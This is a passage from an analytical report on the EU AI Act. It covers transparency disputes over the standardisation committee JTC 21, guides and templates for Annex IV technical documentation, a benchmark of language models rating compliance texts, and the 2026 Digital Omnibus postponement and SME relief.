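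The Commission says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the ruling therefore gives nobody a right to see drafts, minutes or agendas. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

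CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and its code of conduct generally forbids participants to reveal other attendees' identities or employers. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to inform outsiders about JTC 21, refers readers to their national standards body for details because ongoing projects are confidential.

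Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It said large technology companies dominated the committee, and argued that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), describing transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. It had also written that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's 2016 ruling that the Commission must monitor such work in detail.

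In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but do not vote or write the drafts. On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It added that an organisation representing small businesses chairs the working group on quality and risk management. Equinet, the network of the national equality bodies that could one day read the CV firm's file, also takes part.

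The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. Outsiders cannot check its results, which are on a password-protected platform, and the "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to identify. The Commission also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly, although several of its officials can log in to the committee's folders.

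The Commission had a better argument against the campaigners' proposal that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude employees of companies that make AI systems and, with them, much of JTC 21's technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let these employees take part, but it does not explain why the public may not know whom they work for. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

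Anjinho found no maladministration and closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

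The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission regards the standards bodies' rules of procedure as their internal affair. Unless the standards bodies change those rules, most people outside JTC 21 will first see a draft at the public enquiry. For the most delayed standards, that may be too late to change the first edition.

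## 2024–2026: trials of the paperwork, postponement and relief for smaller firms

Without finished standards, companies had to work out for themselves how to follow Annex IV. Public agencies and researchers wrote guides, templates and checklists to help them.

### Guides, templates and 488 questions

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a guide to technical documentation developed from its regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies prepared for the high-risk rules. The guide follows Annex IV point by point and uses two example systems, one for promoting employees and one for awarding public aid. The start-up that provides the promotion system keeps its file in a wiki, names a person responsible for each part and gives restricted access to the notified body, although employment systems don't need one. To keep the file available for ten years, the start-up leaves the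 access details for its backup with a notary.

In its guide, AESIA tells small firms to cover every aspect of the file and advises them to have each person document their own work. It also wrongly says that the Act accepts "equivalent documentation" from them. The negotiators replaced that clause with the simplified form, so a firm that relied on AESIA's statement could produce a file that doesn't meet Annex IV. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus.

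*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical documentation into three templates, for data, models and the finished application. The owner of a dataset can then describe it once, and everyone who trains a model on it can refer to that description. The team filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a model that traces people's outlines in photographs, and a system that watches building sites for hazards. The first two are part of an online shop's tool for recommending clothing sizes, which is unlikely to count as a high-risk use.

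The completed templates include useful warnings that most people in the dataset have light skin and that the outline model's errors vary with body shape. But the shop had already carried out the fairness evaluation for which it built the dataset. The exercise therefore shows that a template can record such findings, but not whether filling one in would uncover them.

Lucaj and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, none of them from a supervisory authority. Most did not know what the Act required them to document. Several found the templates overwhelming and wanted software to record the information while they wrote code. Some saw no reason to document hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model trains, and others worried about giving away trade secrets. The team conceded that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and that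 companies might not be able to keep it up.

Researchers had compared voluntary formats with the Act before. In 2023, Hupont and co-authors identified the information the Act calls for, and a year later they proposed "use case cards", which record a system's intended purpose and the people it involves. Lucaj and colleagues judged that these cards, like model cards and datasheets, cover only part of what the Act requires. The older formats lack the necessary detail on software versions, deployment, human oversight and how the system interacts with other systems. A thorough model card would give the CV firm its test results by group, but the firm would still have to write most of the file.

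The study closest to the CV firm's situation is *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 requirements and 488 questions. One question is which details of a CV the developers assume will predict job performance. To answer it, the developers could remove one detail at a time and record how the score changes.

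At 15 minutes each, 488 answers would take 122 hours, or about three working weeks, and many require a test first. Punzi and colleagues have published a simplified example but have not yet tried the questions on users. One question refers to Article 10(5), which the Omnibus deleted in July 2026 and replaced with Article 4a, so anyone who uses the checklist has to compare it with the amended law.

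Their most important finding is that an inspector could learn more about the rented language model inside the screener than the firm that has to document the screener. The maker of a general-purpose model has to give its business customers only a high-level description, while the details of its training methods and design choices are for the AI Office and the national authorities. The written agreement required by Article 25(4) could close some of this gap, but a small firm has little bargaining power. The AI Office may recommend standard contract terms, but it had published none when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper.

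### Can readers agree on what a file shows?

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge technical documentation as legal experts do. They had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictitious high-risk systems for eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam supervision. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act. They steered a third towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

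Six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated the excerpts from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant), with three of them reading each excerpt. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers called this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one harsh and one lenient rater, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. For one excerpt on risk management in credit scoring, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

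If trained readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same short text, providers such as the CV firm can't be sure an authority will accept their files, however carefully they write them.

The best of the ten language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an agreement of 0.863 with the experts' median score and was within one point of it for 113 of the 120 excerpts. This doesn't mean it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other, because the median smooths out their differences and agreement among the experts was measured with a different statistic. The weakest model, o3 mini, was much too lenient and scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did. All ten models are at least a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

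Marino and colleagues used machine-written excerpts because hardly any real technical documentation files are public. The raters mostly found the excerpts plausible, but a real file is much longer, covers all the requirements together and may contradict itself. More importantly, a lawyer and a language model can agree that a text describes a compliant system even if the description is false.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) therefore separates checks on documents and procedures from tests of how a system behaves. Even some of the items it classes as tests establish only whether the provider has done the testing. An inspector could read the CV screener's signed test report, but would have to run the screener on fresh CVs to know whether it still rejects 19% of suitable older applicants.

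None of these studies measured whether writing a file improves a system or whether reading one helps an authority find a fault. Researchers could test the second fairly easily by planting faults in several systems and giving the files to only half of the inspectors.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), it was part of a programme to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25%, and those of SMEs by 35%, by the end of 2029. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other aids were available, and by August 2028 at the latest. Petri Salminen, president of the small-business association SMEunited, welcomed this in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025), arguing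 that small firms need clear rules and suitable tools before they start work on compliance.

The final law instead sets fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (16 months later than planned) and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (a year later). Companies can plan around these dates, but the rules will now start even if the standards are late again. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

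The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the standards, the guidance and the national authorities were all late. They feared that keeping the original date would significantly raise compliance costs. The EU's data protection authorities warned that later dates could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. In its critique *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the think tank Jacques Delors Centre said the Commission could have examined how the delay would affect the people the rules protect, but did not. It also pointed out that companies might already have spent money preparing for August 2026.

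For some systems the delay could last much longer than 16 months. Article 111 exempts those already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider later significantly changes their design. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit sold in time exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the CV firm sells version 3.2 to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without a technical file. Its plan to retrain the screener every three months might end the exemption, but the Omnibus leaves open whether retraining on new data is a significant change.

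This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Redesigning the screener to be fairer to older applicants might trigger the full documentation duty, while the unfair version would stay exempt. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

### What changed in the documentation duties

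Several changes help SMEs, which have fewer than 250 staff, and small mid-caps, the next size up, which have fewer than 750.

| Rule | Before the Omnibus | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for the technical file | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
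| Commission's template for the monitoring plan | Compulsory for all providers | Voluntary |

The European Parliament and Council argued that small mid-caps face similar administrative difficulties to SMEs, and that a growing firm should not suddenly have to follow the rules for large companies. But a firm's size is a poor guide to how many people its software affects, as the Commission argued in 2021. The Frankfurt School (2026), a business school, objected to the same size classes in another part of the digital package, saying they make the law less clear. The table supports that objection, since a firm with 300 staff may use the simplified form for its technical documentation but not the simplified rules for quality management.

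The change to quality management could save firms more money than the form, because quality management accounts for most of the estimated compliance cost. The CV firm, with 60 employees, now qualifies if it is independent. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which elements a firm may simplify, and the law sets no deadline for them.

Another change concerns companies that turn someone else's product into a high-risk system. If a recruitment company adapts a software house's tool for sorting customers' emails so that it ranks job applicants, the recruitment company becomes the provider. The software house must now give the recruitment company enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the tool. The software house risks a fine if it refuses, but it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers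 may not turn the tool into a high-risk system. One sentence in the licence terms may be enough, so many software houses will probably add one.

For regulated products, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because product law already provides equal or better protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15, including the technical file and the instructions for use. It could spare a manufacturer from documenting the same risk twice, but the limits may not lower the overall level of protection. The Act's direct regime no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

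### Can a shorter form hold all of Annex IV?

The Omnibus keeps all nine points, so the simplified form has to cover them. Neither the 2024 Act nor the Omnibus sets a deadline for the form, and it is unclear whether the Commission has drafted it. Until the form exists, a small firm has to write an ordinary file.

The form has also become harder to design. The 2024 Act required the Commission to tailor it to small and microenterprises, but it now has to suit a company with 700 staff as well.

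Parts of Annex IV are easy to shorten. The CV firm could give the screener's version, hardware and connections to other software in a few boxes, and attach the declaration of conformity as it is. The test results are harder to shorten. If the form had a single box for accuracy, the firm could truthfully enter 87% without reporting that the screener rejects 19% of suitable older applicants. To include that information, the form needs separate lines for each group and each kind of error, plus room to explain the choice of metric.

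The tests take just as long with a shorter form. The firm still has to find experienced recruiters, have them judge thousands of CVs and sign the report. So although a shorter form can cover every element of Annex IV, it mainly saves writing time. It can save much more only if the Commission also accepts less evidence.

The form could still help small firms by showing them how much documentation is enough. Lucaj and colleagues' interviewees complained about the lack of standards and about compliance products that small firms cannot afford. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), companies and others had repeatedly told the Commission that they often needed clearer explanations more than different rules.

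However, only notified bodies have to accept a completed form, and they do not assess most Annex III systems. A market surveillance authority could still decide that the CV firm's short answers fail to show that the screener meets the Act's requirements.

### What the relief might save

There is no reliable estimate of what the simplified form will save. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155b in savings* attributes €225 million a year to simplified documentation. But the Jacques Delors Centre, which examined the Commission's staff document, links €222.75 million to ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The figures are so close that they probably come from the same calculation, which would leave only about €2 million for everything else. The final law also kept a weaker version of the training duty, so companies may not save the full €222.75 million.

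The Commission expects the whole digital package, which also covers data protection and cybersecurity, to save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre objects that the Commission counted only savings and left out the cost of adapting to new rules and any loss of protection. The Commission's own guidelines for preparing laws call for an assessment of indirect costs and benefits. The objection is fair, and it resembles the criticism of the 2021 cost study for counting only costs.

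For example, the Commission proposed to end registration in the public database for systems on the Annex III list whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules. The industry association Connect Europe supported this, while civil society organisations strongly opposed it. The Commission estimated the saving at €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies about 1,500 companies. The total is less than the CV firm alone might spend on compliance in its first year if it had to build a quality management system. The legislators kept the registration requirement but shortened the entries.
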